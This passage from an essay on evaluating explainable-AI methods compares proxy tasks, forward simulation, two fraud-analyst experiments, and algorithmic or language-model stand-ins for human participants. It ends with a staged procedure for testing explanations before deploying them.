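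They think the results differ because people must study the AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but can ignore it when making a decision. A third study weakly supports this idea. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard research technique, can change the result it is supposed to help explain. But these participants were mostly graduate students, who may have differed from the online participants in other ways.

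The explanations as a whole also look less useful on the real task. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% when they saw its answers, and 74% when they also saw its explanations. Explanations helped, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

### Forward simulation as a measure of understanding

Forward simulation is easy to get wrong, even as a test of understanding. If people see an explanation of the same case whose output they have to predict, it may give away the answer. LIME, for instance, reports an estimated probability for the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point to three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction.

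They tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward simulation test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The model was wrong on half of the new cases, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer. In a second test, they saw the model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to an edited version. (This is an easier-to-run version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation.)

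Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, and only two clearly helped anywhere. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 percentage points on records of people's income. Showing a similar typical case raised it by 9.5 points when students had to predict the AI's answers to edited cases. These results come from 20 comparisons that used overlapping data, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. In forward simulation, where students predicted answers to unedited cases, the typical-case method had an estimated effect of −2.6 points. Two closely related tests may therefore rank methods differently, though margins of error of around 9 points leave this uncertain.

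The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had given its answer. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the accuracy of the students' predictions. This range allows for a modest relationship, but such ratings can't replace a test. An explanation that combined four methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

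For some users, such as the operator in DARPA's program, the job itself is to predict what the model will do. An auditor may also need to know how a model would treat a different applicant. Forward simulation is close to an application-grounded test for these users, though the same experiment can be only a proxy for a radiologist's work.

### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Tests with professionals also depend heavily on how researchers set them up. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. A model scores each payment for risk, and people check the payments it can't classify with confidence. The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone, then also saw the model's score, and finally also saw explanations listing the six features that contributed most to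 the score. The explanation methods were LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of Shapley values) and TreeInterpreter.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked on the original experiment, repeated it with the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They made seven changes to bring it closer to the analysts' normal work.

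| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent transactions | 50%, by selection | 15%, the actual rate |
| Measure of success | Accuracy | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or refer to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |
| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
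| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | Comparable in all conditions |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

The share of fraud differed between the experiments, which affects what analysts expect to see and how their accuracy should be interpreted. Someone who approved every payment would be right 50% of the time in the first experiment and about 85% in the second.

The new measure of success takes into account that mistakes have different costs. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 85 of them legitimate. Amarasinghe and colleagues value a legitimate order at $400, since the customer will probably return, so the retailer could earn at most 85 × 400 = $34,000. Blocking a legitimate order costs $80 on average, because some customers pay another way and few leave for good. Letting a fraud through costs $300, which includes penalties and the further fraud it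 may attract. If the analyst blocks 10 legitimate orders and misses 8 frauds, then

*loss = (10 × 80 + 8 × 300) / 34,000 = 9.4%*

The analyst is right on 82 of the 100 orders. Accuracy would rise to 87% if the analyst blocked five fewer legitimate orders or caught five more frauds, but the first change would reduce the loss to 8.2% and the second would reduce it to 5.0%.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second | Revenue lost, second | Seconds per decision, second |
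|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate. Explanations did not reduce losses, and two of the three methods made the analysts significantly slower than the score alone. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy and the greatest losses of any condition. These differences could be due to chance, but they show how the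 choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

The two experiments disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that the first experiment found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The results that clearly reversed between the experiments were those for the score.

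It is also hard to say which of the seven changes mattered. The analysts had more experience the second time and always saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which would make the placebos look better than they were.

Both experiments count as application-grounded, with professionals, real data and a model in daily use, but even the second had to simplify the task. The researchers assumed that referring a transaction takes ten minutes and always leads to the right decision. The analysts referred 5.9% of transactions without the score and 2.2% with it, so the ten-minute assumption accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision. In the interviews, the analysts said their managers' priorities change with the client and the season, for example around Black Friday. Some analysts also seem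 to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have at work.

### Replacing the participants with an algorithm

Since professionals are scarce, some researchers first test an explanation without people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train an algorithm on the information a participant would see and the correct answers to the questions the participant would face, then test it on new cases. If the algorithm does better with an explanation than without one, the explanation contains something that points to the answer, or at least makes the answer easier to find.

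Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with people recruited online, 20 for each kind of information. One task was to say whether a model's output would rise if a feature increased. Another was to detect a fault in a model's training data, where the average age had replaced the ages of some high earners. The researchers tested LIME, SHAP (which computes Shapley values), and GAMs, which are models that add up a separate contribution from each feature so that people can read them directly.

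| Correct answers | Raising a feature: algorithm | Raising a feature: people | Faulty data: algorithm | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm correctly identified the methods that helped people. LIME was the best method for the first task and the worst of the three for the second, which is good evidence that no method is best for every task.

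A third comparison, on forward simulation, is less convincing. The human results that Chen and colleagues took from Hase and Bansal match averages that combine forward simulation with the test on edited cases. The algorithm also saw an explanation of the case it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal deliberately avoided in their study.

If the algorithm has plenty of examples and still does no better with an explanation, a person who knows nothing else about the task is unlikely to learn the answer from that explanation. This is a good reason to drop a method before paying for a trial, but there are exceptions. The algorithm may be badly suited to the data. An expert may also have knowledge that the algorithm lacks, like the reader who works out why "Chicago" is suspicious in a review of a Chicago hotel. And explanations can change decisions without informing anyone, as the randomly shaded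 heatmaps probably did.

A success is weaker evidence, because the algorithm processes every number and never gets tired or bored. With SHAP, it detected the faulty data every time. People succeeded about two thirds of the time, even with charts summarising 1,000 cases. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for choosing which explanations to test on people. Calculating how much an ideal reasoner could gain is similarly useful before a trial.

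### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions and answer the same questions as a person, without training for the task. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat a study of two kinds of explanation. The best models reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical results. They did well at predicting the AI's output but badly on questions about confidence, so they would be a poor choice for studying trust.

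*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far, with 14 language models and adapted versions of five human studies. It tested whether models rank explanations in the same order as people do, even if their scores differ. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), agreement averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.76 for a study of film recommendations to 0.51 for a study of advice to rejected loan applicants.

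They also work out when the order will survive. Suppose people score 64 with one explanation and 61 with another, while a language model scores 84 and 82. The model is about 20 points too high in both cases, so the order stays the same. If it scored 84 and 85, the order would reverse, because its error of 20 points for the first explanation and 24 for the second differ by more than the 3 points between the human scores. In general, the order is safe if

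*|error₁ − error₂| < |human score₁ − human score₂|*

Language models are therefore less reliable the closer two explanations are in quality, and close comparisons are also the ones researchers find hardest to settle in studies with people.

The average of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the five studies compare only three conditions, so a random order would match the human order exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. In one of these studies, people's average scores were 59.0%, 61.4% and 63.6%, so the human order could easily change if the study were repeated. The loan study tested whether models, like people, are less willing to follow advice that requires bigger changes, rather than comparing kinds of explanation. Claude 4.8 Opus was also inconsistent, matching the human order exactly in two studies but scoring −0.5 in a third, where participants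 used explanations to improve a classifier.

In one text classification task, the language models were so accurate on their own that explanations could improve their accuracy only slightly. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis, but it shows why language models may be poor stand-ins for users. Explanations help people because people overlook things, forget and lack certain knowledge. A language model with different weaknesses may not need the same help.

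Other researchers are more sceptical. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of questions slightly, which greatly changed their meaning. Language models' answers then diverged from people's, even for a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people, though they don't generalise this result to the method as a whole.

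It is safer to use simulated participants to improve a study before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to check whether people from different groups are likely to understand a question as the researchers intend. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because the researchers still ask people afterwards. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test explanations at scale, likewise presents its results as an approximation and a reason to invest in human studies. Kenny and colleagues also say that their method should not replace user testing.

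### Common faults in studies with people

Human studies also have faults, such as missing comparisons. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment in which five anaesthetists tried to predict which patients would run short of oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than without AI. But nobody tested them with the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions. A study needs that condition, and preferably a placebo as well.

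Small samples are another problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% correct, researchers need about 1,100 independent decisions in each condition. Jesus and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 15 points, which few explanations are likely to produce. With 500 decisions per condition, Amarasinghe and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points in accuracy, so they might have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit. Repeated decisions by the same three people are also weak evidence of how other analysts would perform.

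Adding participants doesn't help much if they differ from the people who will use the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) studied 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models and were interested in AI research. They may read a model's explanation quite differently from someone who rarely uses language models.

Most studies also last only one session. The fraud analysts pointed out that in their normal work they regularly get feedback on their performance and errors. With that feedback, they might learn which explanations deserve attention, or learn sooner to ignore them all. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that researchers include a training period followed by a performance review, and count only the decisions made afterwards.

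Finally, researchers often ask people what they think of an explanation instead of measuring what they do with it. The fraud analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they did not decide better or refer fewer cases. They were less confident with the placebos, so they could apparently tell these were poor, but their results hardly changed. Ratings still help show whether people will use a system at all, but researchers should report them alongside performance.

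Psychologists from the DARPA program have written about such standards. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists a 2021 paper with Hoffman that draws lessons from intelligent tutoring systems, and a 2023 paper, led by Gary Klein, on the "minimum necessary rigor" for evaluating people and AI systems that work together. Tutoring is a helpful comparison because the obvious way to test a tutoring program is to see what students can do afterwards without it.

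### When a cheap test is enough

Researchers can reasonably defend using simplified tasks and stand-in users. Buçinca and colleagues, despite their results, accept that realistic experiments take a lot of time and money and could slow progress. Sometimes there aren't enough experts for a large trial, whatever the budget. The three fraud analysts, for example, were the partner organisation's entire staff for this kind of work.

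A realistic trial can also be hard to learn from. The results of the fraud experiments apply to one retailer, one model and one screen layout, and a company may replace its model before the researchers publish. In a simplified experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, as Lage and colleagues did with the length and structure of rules. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed seven things to make their experiment more realistic, so they can't say which change affected the outcome.

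Both sides could accept a procedure that starts with cheap tests and moves to expensive ones only if the results justify it. Before testing, researchers would write down who the explanation is for, what those people will do with it, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and the smallest benefit worth having.

| Test | A poor result is a reason to | A good result supports the claim that |
|---|---|---|
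| Compare the explanation with the model's behaviour | Stop presenting it as an account of the model | It reflects the model in the cases tested |
| Calculate the possible gain and train an algorithm on the explanation | Choose another method or task | It contains useful information |
| Try it on a few people, perhaps after language models | Fix the wording or the display | People can understand it well enough for a trial |
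| Run a trial with the intended users and real cases | Leave it out of the system | It helps these users with this task |
| Keep measuring after people start to use it | Withdraw or revise it | The benefit lasts |

A hospital that wants heatmaps for its X-ray classifier would first check whether they highlight a chest drain when the classifier's score depends on it. It would then estimate how many errors radiologists could avoid if they used the heatmaps perfectly. If that number is tiny, a trial would waste the radiologists' time. Otherwise, the hospital would compare radiologists working without the AI, with its flags alone, with flags and real heatmaps, and with flags and false heatmaps. The trial would include patients with and without drains in their usual proportions.

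Not every researcher has to complete every stage. Someone who invents a new method can stop after the second stage and report that its explanations are faithful and informative. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the test would match the claim as long as the paper doesn't also say that the explanations help doctors.

People who prioritize faithfulness and people who prioritize usefulness would still disagree about an explanation that fails the faithfulness test but does well in the trial. A hospital could keep such an explanation as advice about the patient, like the language model's list of evidence for and against a diagnosis, but it would have no grounds for presenting it as a description of how the model works.
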